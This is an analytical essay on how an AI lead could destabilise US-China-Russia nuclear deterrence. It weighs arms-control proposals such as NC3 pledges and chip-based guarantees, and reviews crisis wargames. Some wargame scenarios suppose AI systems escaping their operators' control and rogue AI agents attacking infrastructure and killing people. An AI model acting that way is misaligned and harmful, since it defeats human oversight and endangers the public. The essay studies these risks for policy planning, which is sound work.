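Better AI could confirm warnings faster or expose false alarms, giving leaders more time to decide. But a race could take that time away if both sides use AI to find and attack targets more quickly, because each would have to respond sooner. The flash war Brundage describes could also damage warning or communications systems before leaders understood what was happening.

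Catching up could make a trailing state feel more secure about its ability to retaliate. China might learn how American software finds mobile launchers and develop better ways to hide them. But the United States would see the same skills used against its own forces. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists rely on mutual vulnerability for stability, and that superintelligence could end that vulnerability. As long as the race continues, each government has to worry that the other will end it first. A state far behind can reduce this fear more simply by funding decoys, better communications or more submarine patrols, which protect its deterrent whether or not it catches up.

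Racing is most dangerous when AI is used in launch decisions. A government that believes every month counts will find it hard to spend a year testing a warning system when it thinks its rival's is already in service. The trailing state is under more pressure to skip the tests, and it is also likely to have the weaker model. It can compete hard in commercial AI and still keep a slower schedule for nuclear systems, but its leaders would have to accept that their rival might move faster.

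## Can agreements and reassurance limit the danger of a lead?

In a race, neither side knows how far the other will go, but the two could agree on limits. The pledge Mazarr proposes, not to attack AI projects, would mostly restrain the state that is behind and afraid. To make that state less afraid, the leader would have to accept limits too, and its rival would have to believe the leader was keeping them.

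### What a leader would gain

A lead in AI doesn't protect a country from everything its rival can do. If Chinese AI could disrupt American nuclear command one time in 50, the United States would be in danger even if American AI could disrupt China's half the time. The leading country may therefore want nobody to have such tools, and it may have to give up its own to achieve that. The leading country is also safer if its rival isn't frightened enough to launch on warning.

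The price can be high, because a weapon that threatens a rival's nuclear forces would also reduce the leader's losses if war came anyway. Suppose a nuclear war would cost the leader *H*, or a smaller amount, *h*, if it had this weapon. It thinks the chance of war is *p* if it keeps the weapon and *q* if it gives it up. Giving it up is worthwhile if

*qH* < *ph*.

If *H* is 100 and *h* is 70, the agreement has to cut the chance of war by more than 30%. If better AI reduces *h* to 10, the cut has to exceed 90%. A leader is therefore easiest to persuade before the weapon works well, but at that stage it may not know what it would be giving up. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new as one obstacle to agreement.

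The United States, the current leader, isn't eager to agree to limits on AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and add no guardrails, according to The Business Times' *‘Thucydides Trap’, Taiwan warning and AI divide*. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI. A country that is behind has more to gain from limits, though Beijing also worries about AI's effect on the Communist Party's control at home.

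### Why would the trailing state believe it?

A promise is easy to doubt when the state making it is growing stronger. The 1972 treaty on missile defences suited two superpowers that each feared the other's missiles. By 2002 a much weaker Russia had replaced the Soviet Union. The United States legally withdrew that year, after giving six months' notice, and went on to build defences the treaty had banned. Chinese and Russian officials could reasonably expect the United States to leave an AI agreement in the same way once its lead had grown.

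The trailing state needs to trust the leader less if breaking the agreement would take a long time. If the leader needed 18 months to field a forbidden weapon and the trailing state could notice and respond within 12, the trailing state would be ready first even if the leader had always meant to cheat. Effective decoys and spare communication links shorten the response, so a state that has them can accept agreements that would be reckless for a more vulnerable state.

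### Promises about nuclear command

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The agreement contains little else, and it requires very little of either side because AI may still advise the person who decides.

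Trump and Xi seem to have extended the idea to other weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump only that they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

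None of this stops one country from attacking the other's command system. Two scholars proposed rules on such attacks in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the September summit. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Under either rule, a general could still order such an attack, so a full non-interference pledge would also have to ban attacks ordered by humans.

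| Promise | What it would require | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | A person in every launch decision | Almost never, since the evidence is in guarded command centres |
| No AI-initiated attack on NC3 | Human approval of any such cyberattack | It might see the attack, but not whether a person ordered it |
| No peacetime intrusion into NC3 | Spies keep out of those networks | Sometimes, if defenders find the intruder and can trace it |
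| No attack on warning satellites | Armed forces spare them even in a conventional war | Usually, and within minutes or hours |

The first promise is believable even though nobody can check it, because few governments want to hand their nuclear weapons to software. It could fail if a government came to fear that its leaders would not survive an attack. Jiang also worries that the two countries will use the same words to mean different things, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Some definitions, for example, count an officer as in control if he has 30 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation.

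A pledge to leave NC3 alone has a different weakness. The parties would have to know which systems it covers, and many of those systems also serve conventional forces. In a war over Taiwan, the pledge would require China to spare satellites that carried orders to the American ships it was fighting. A country could move its nuclear traffic to separate satellites, but that is expensive and would show an enemy which satellites its nuclear forces depend on.

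Two older agreements could serve as models. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. But those lists cover places such as reactors, and a list of secret command posts would be much harder to hand over. The United States and the Soviet Union made a more modest agreement in 1971, to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement wouldn't stop an intruder, but it would give the victim an alternative to raising its alert level.

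### A guarantee built into the chips

A broader agreement would protect the rival's deterrent by barring the leader from developing AI that could find the rival's submarines and launchers or disable its command system. Satellite images can't show whether the leader is complying. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for Britain's research agency ARIA, considers whether the AI chips could provide that evidence.

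Each chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done and what it would do in future. The system would need four things:

1. **A design that rivals trust.** Two hostile blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They could even put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.
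2. **Honest production.** Inspectors from both sides would watch the factories, test random samples and send each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.
3. **Records.** An international body would keep a register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres.
4. **A search for cheats.** Intelligence agencies would look for secret factories, stockpiles of ordinary chips and tampering. Governments would have to punish what they found.

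The chips could then report what they had run, leaving governments to respond to violations, or they could block anything that broke agreed rules. For instance, a processor might confirm that a model had trained only on an approved dataset that contained no recordings of submarines. It could answer yes or no without revealing the data.

A rule against using AI to track missile launchers would be difficult to write, because a model that learns to follow lorries in satellite pictures of American motorways may also be able to follow launchers in China. Aarne and Petrie also discuss guarantees about the balance of power, which might limit how much computing each side could use. Computing power is easier to measure than a model's purpose, but the United States has about seven times as much of it as China and would have to give up part of its lead.

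Cheating on a large scale would be fairly easy to catch. If a state slips *n* compromised chips into production and inspectors test a fraction *p* of all chips at random, the chance that they test at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Compromised chips | Chance of detection if inspectors test 1 in 1,000 | Chance of detection if inspectors test 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
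| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against secret training runs, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but it works badly against small violations. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and only a few chips to break rules about how it uses one. These small violations are the greater danger to a nuclear deterrent. A state searching satellite images for a hundred launchers might do most of its forbidden work on a small cluster, using a model it had trained legally.

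Ordinary chips are another problem, because millions of them are already in use. Beijing would have to declare hundreds of thousands that smugglers brought into the country. Old chips matter less as newer ones outperform them, so the system would get stronger with time. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow quickly but that very high assurance would take longer. Governments may not have long before AI automates much of its own development.

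Rules built into chips could appeal to a trailing state because the leader couldn't simply change its mind. To break a rule, the leader would have to tamper with the hardware or build more, and someone might notice. But the trailing state would also have to trust a device that could be used against it. Researchers have long suspected the American NSA of planting weaknesses in encryption standards, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which the company denied. Matching processors from two blocs would reduce some of this suspicion. They would also suit countries outside both blocs, provided that the blocs didn't collude.

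Limits on other equipment, such as missile interceptors, could also reduce some of the danger of an AI lead. AI can't shoot down a missile without interceptors, and a rival can count the ones in orbit. However, the United States plans to expand its missile defences with the "Golden Dome" system that Trump announced in January 2025.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Many people would like to govern AI development as a whole. Scher and colleagues, for example, would halt dangerous advances altogether. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why ordinary arms control is a poor model for this. They place AI in a "dead zone" for two reasons:

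- Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Anyone can tell an intercontinental missile from an airliner, but the model that plans a company's deliveries might also plan an army's.
- AI is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology can also serve civilian or military ends, but it occupies a narrow niche. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant without learning much about a country's banks or tank divisions.

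An inspector looking for forbidden AI would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Andrew Coe had earlier argued that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to reveal cheating often reveal too much else. This exposure hurts a trailing state most. China has long relied on secrecy to protect a small arsenal, and an inspection of its military data centres could show the United States how China hides its launchers.

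Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable instead of trying to control all AI. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set standards for military systems, such as watermarks that others can verify, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for approved systems and help with compliance costs, and companies that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets.

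Rivals have colluded like this before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries met in London and agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. The two superpowers competed in almost everything else, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The group still exists. An AI cartel would differ in having to restrain its own members' armies rather than other countries' weapons.

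AI rivalry could be less frightening if military systems were easy to tell from civilian ones. In the earlier example, a spy agency detected 40 of 50 bids for AI dominance and raised 95 false alarms. If labelling military systems cut the false alarms to 19, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 30% to 68%. But some governments would pass off military projects as civilian. If the agency then detected only 20 of the bids, it would miss 30 instead of ten, and just over half of its alarms would be correct.

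The main objection to the cartel is that a watermark can't identify military systems whose owners leave it off, and those are the worrying ones. Finding them could require the intrusive inspections that the plan was supposed to avoid. Distinct military hardware helps somewhat, since a large military project on civilian chips would need many people to keep quiet, including employees of companies that could lose foreign customers. This check is probably stronger in the United States than in China, where the state has more power over companies and the press, so Beijing might gain more from cheating.

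Downloadable models cause a further problem, because an army can remove the label from a public model and run it on its own machines. Smaller countries may also see the cartel as a way to keep them behind, and Chinese officials could say the same of American chip controls. China would be very unlikely to join a cartel that left those controls in place.

Hendrycks and colleagues would use threats of sabotage to obtain openness. The cartel relies on money and market access, which are much safer but may be too weak to restrain a government that expects AI to decide who dominates the world.

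### Diplomacy in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. Washington wants a new agreement to include China, but no negotiations are under way. In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement.

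On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limiting or managing nuclear weapons. Their countries already belong to a nuclear dialogue that began in 2010 and has achieved little. More encouragingly, Xi didn't repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control with them.

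Earlier talks failed because of disputes over other issues. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States ended its dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Any AI agreement could fail in the same way, and the two countries would need it most during a crisis over Taiwan.

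Talks on AI have gone somewhat further. In September Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the American administration's name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Lonergan classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and don't change the balance of power. They have no means of verification or enforcement.

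An incident channel could help if an AI system broke into a command network without orders, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Trump meets with Putin and Xi in China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Xi has since called for crisis communication among the three powers. But Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, which gave China another reason to doubt that the leading AI power wanted a stable balance.

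Perry World House began a project in November to look for agreements that cover both AI and nuclear weapons. It thinks these may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone, because governments are worried about AI and have already made modest progress. It also sees an advantage in the role of private companies, whose testing standards are already partly public. It rejects the objection that AI changes too quickly for diplomacy, arguing that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would have years to work. That argument is weakest for cyberattacks, where a new model can be useful within days.

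The easiest next steps may have little to do with AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before missile tests. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily gave notice of its Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a 24-hour crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow. Beijing might accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the same number as in New START, because China would probably stay below it even if it loaded every launcher. The limit would restrain Washington and Moscow more, and nobody would verify it.

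### Effects on nuclear command and control

| Question | Promises about NC3 | Guarantee built into chips | Standards for military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it touch warning or launch systems? | Yes, mainly by keeping intruders out | Only if inspectors check military chips | Possibly, if labels show which systems serve nuclear forces |
| Does it give leaders more time? | Yes, if the other side answers the phone | Yes, if it makes launch on warning seem unnecessary | Little direct effect |
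| Does it reduce fear for the ability to retaliate? | It helps with the command system, but not with hidden launchers | Yes, as long as both sides trust the chips | A little, by making civilian AI look less threatening |
| Does it discourage AI in launch decisions? | Yes, though AI can still advise | Only if the rules cover it | Only if the standards cover it |

Promises about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) do best on this test relative to what they require of governments, and governments could make them now. Verification should stay outside the command system, since a foreign-designed processor inside it would give the system's owner another reason for fear in a crisis. Sudden evidence of cheating is also dangerous, because a government that had kept its submarines in port because it trusted an agreement might have only days to send them out, and its rival would see them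 leaving.

North Korea, India and Pakistan are not part of any agreement that the United States, China and Russia are discussing. If the United States and China promised to leave each other's command systems alone, Kim Jong Un would still have good reason to expect an attack on his. The United States could easily draft a similar promise to North Korea, but it would be giving up the option of striking first against the nuclear power it has the best chance of disarming.

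## What do people choose when a rival's lead appears in a crisis exercise?

No government has faced a rival with a decisive AI lead, so nobody knows how leaders would react. The nearest thing to evidence is crisis exercises, in which officials and experts play the leaders of a threatened country and respond to invented news. These exercises show which arguments persuade people under pressure, but not whether their choices would work.

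### A simulated meeting of the president's advisers

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND runs its "Day After AGI" exercises. All the reports in the series share that title. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss options from their imaginary staffs and recommend one to the president. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again.

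Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat each scenario with different groups. Rich Girven of RAND says it had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, and he describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Notetakers therefore focus on the information, capabilities and plans that players wished they had, which makes the exercises more useful for finding gaps in American planning than for forecasting what a president would do.

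### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support because, it claims, its system has reached AGI. The players therefore face a possible Chinese lead and then a possible American one, and cannot be sure of either.

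Players who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Players' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

Players also disagreed about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Ideas for speeding up American progress included capital investment, looser energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

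This pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which a physical attack on a rival's AI project made sense only to a state that feared a disastrous defeat. However, the exercise doesn't show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused anyone to choose a tougher policy. Players who already distrusted China might have been more inclined to accept both the belief and the policy. RAND could test whether the belief affects policy choices by telling half of the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that rivals would catch up within a year.

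The players also saw the crisis only from the US side. In the second turn, Chinese officials would see an American company claiming to have AGI and the US government considering whether to help it. If the government gave the company extra money and classified data, they might see this as the bid for dominance that MAIM's supporters expect a rival to sabotage.

### Cyber Surprise

In the Cyber Surprise exercise, China already has a better AI system than the United States. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of RAND's findings, covers six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior officials. American intelligence discovers that China's system, called LING MAO, can write software, analyse it and repair its flaws. The United States has long had secret access to Chinese networks, but it begins to lose that access as LING MAO fixes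 their vulnerabilities.

Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others cripple networks in Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove it is responsible. LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to escalate by sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several reasoned in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Yet they had little reliable information about what LING MAO could do, or even about how far comparable American models had come.

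China's repairs to its own software were the first thing to alarm the participants. A state trying to withstand a rival's lead should make such repairs, but they also removed America's means of spying and sabotage. A country that hardens its networks very quickly may therefore provoke the attack it fears. Making the repairs more slowly would be less alarming but would leave the networks exposed for longer.

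Rapidly shrinking access to a rival's systems can make it rational to attack before knowing whether an attack is necessary. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government thinks there is a 40% chance its rival will use a new system against it, causing a loss of 100. Sabotage today has a 50% chance of preventing that loss, and retaliation for any attempt would cause an expected loss of 10. Acting now gains 10 on average (0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 10). The government could instead wait a week to learn its rival's intentions and act only if the threat is real. Waiting is better if the chance of success falls only to 45%, which gives an average gain of 14, but worse if it falls to 25%, which gives an average gain of 6.

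Players asked for safer options, including plans made before a crisis for protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and working with allies. Without those plans, sabotage may have looked better than it should have, because it was one of the few things players could imagine doing immediately.

### Who is the enemy?

Uncertainty about the attacker was even more important in another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times in 2025. A huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond forcefully to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to stop it spreading, but the government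 could hardly do that while also responding forcefully to China.

In the second turn, players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. A government that had already mobilised against China would then have needed China's help. This is a strong argument for Smith and colleagues' "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is responsible. Players suggested hardening infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that attackers might have entered, and preparing to stop dangerous robots and drones.

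Retaliation is also difficult when an attack builds gradually. In the seven Societal Warfare games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, China inflames Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference in time to respond, and they doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough.

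### Members of Congress against an AI

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran an exercise for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The members played the United States. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent of the same name played China after being trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

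The scenario is set in summer 2027. China surrounds Taiwan with a huge military exercise, and American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as AI software that plans deliveries. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

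1. The members spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days.
2. The members protected the main transport centres but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and computer services that shipping companies and the military use.
3. The members kept defending a broad range of targets. Red Kraken went after undefended AI logistics software, aiming to corrupt the information behind decisions instead of stopping the trains or cranes.

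The exercise gives a plausible picture of how China might gain a few days at a critical moment, but the rules strongly favoured the attacker. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender places three on every target. An attacker that can see this needs six tokens to win at a target, so it can win at five. Red Kraken seems to have had this advantage, since it chose its targets in response to the members' choices. It also learned from discovered operations, which may differ from those China has kept hidden.

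CSIS reports choices about defence, so its results are evidence about hardening and little else. The members also had wider questions to discuss, including whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The organisers asked reporters to leave so that members could speak freely, and CSIS's account doesn't include their answers.

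### Exercises with nuclear command at stake

No published exercise seems to combine a rival's lead in AGI with a threat to the nuclear command system (NC3). The closest one, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), is about cyber weapons in general. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

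The researchers randomly varied what each team knew about NC3. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon against them. The rest were in both situations or neither. In the first scenario the neighbour seizes a disputed region, and in the second it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

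| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon against the neighbour's NC3 | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness in its own NC3 | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness in its own NC3 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The teams with an advantage were more dangerous. Of those with a cyber weapon and no weakness, 45% used the weapon in the first scenario and 82% in the second. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. All nine teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. If about half of all teams had it and it had no effect on nuclear use, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

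Teams that feared for their own command system mostly became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. This suggests that an immediate nuclear strike is less likely, but the leading state would also hope to exploit such caution through coercion. Some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automated it. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only its NC3. These choices support the earlier worry that a frightened state may protect its deterrent in ways that make accidental war more likely.

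The teams played against a script rather than a live opponent, which is an important gap in the game. They couldn't frighten an opponent and then have to deal with its fear, as Schelling's householder and burglar do. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unusually powerful, and they think a real one would be unlikely to work so well unless the target's NC3 had very few backups.

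CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tests what happens when a state doesn't know how much AI its nuclear rival uses. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a simulated crisis that grew into conventional attacks on early-warning radars and airfields. Only about half of them knew the rival's level of AI. The two groups saw similar risks of nuclear escalation. But after the largest attacks, the players who knew preferred limited strikes, while the others chose a stronger conventional response.

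With only about 15 players in each group, a standard statistical test would usually fail to detect a difference between 30% and 60% in how many players made a given choice. The groups' similar views of nuclear risk are therefore weak evidence that uncertainty about AI is harmless. The difference in conventional strikes is more worrying, since such strikes could damage equipment that nuclear forces also use.

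Similar pressure to automate appeared in a US Army exercise in May 2026, in which an enemy's AI attacked military networks, arguably faster than people could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation (Breaking Defense, 2026). He was talking about defending Army networks, but a government that relaxed human control over network defense during a crisis might find it harder to resist relaxing it over nuclear launches.

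### The choices compared

| Strategy | Where it appeared | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and the CSIS exercise with Congress | To protect infrastructure and isolate infected systems |
| Retaliation | Robot Insurgency and the two nuclear crisis games | To respond forcefully to China, or to strike an imaginary attacker's forces |
| Sabotage | Cyber Surprise, and possibly Two Moonshots | To disable LING MAO, or to hold back Chinese AI |
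| Racing | Two Moonshots, and Cyber Surprise if theft counts | To give American companies money, energy and data, or to steal a better model |
| Agreement | Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency | To reach an understanding with China, or to fight a rogue AI together |

Players often chose whatever the scenario made easiest to imagine. They turned to sabotage when the scenario involved a secret Chinese system, and they proposed port defences when the game was about defending ports. *Two Moonshots* is more informative than most because players with the same facts still disagreed about whether to race or negotiate, though none of them had to live with the consequences of racing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which covers 26 other games about AI's economic effects, players warned that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could make the United States less stable, and they found no easy way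 to resolve this tension.

### How far to trust the results

Six runs can reveal a common reaction but may miss a rare and disastrous one. If 10% of groups would choose to attack a rival's data centres, there is a 53% chance that none of six groups would do so. Running more sessions helps more than adding people to each room, because players in the same room influence one another. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario about an AI-designed virus that had 119 participants but only ten group discussions.

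Most of the players have never made this kind of decision in office. Of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, seven were current or former principals and 33 were analysts. Nearly all these exercises are also American in outlook, although 29% of the players in the cyber-nuclear game came from other countries, and RAND has run 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios, according to its *Infinite Potential* series. But European and American players can't show how China's leaders would respond to an American lead, and an AI trained on past Chinese hacking is a poor substitute for those leaders.

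The organisers also invent the facts, including how good a rival's AI is and how soon its effects appear. Players who learn that a system like LING MAO exists don't have to wonder whether it is a rumour, but real officials would. Players also face no real consequences for a bad choice, which could make them more reckless than a president or more willing to take political risks for peace.

A two-hour exercise mostly captures first reactions, which can change. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards bombing the Soviet missiles. After several days of argument, he chose a naval blockade. Players who favoured sabotage in Cyber Surprise might also have changed their minds with more time, although each day of delay in that scenario would have reduced their access to Chinese networks.

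Researchers can run many more games cheaply with AI players, but the players' behaviour is hard to interpret. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate. Running more games wouldn't solve this problem if the same quirk of the model affected all of them.

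RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a newer game that addresses the central question more directly. It is designed to find out when the United States or China might attack the other's AI projects and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect that choice. The game would be most informative if Chinese and American players each played both countries, because that would help separate the effect of being behind from the effect of nationality.
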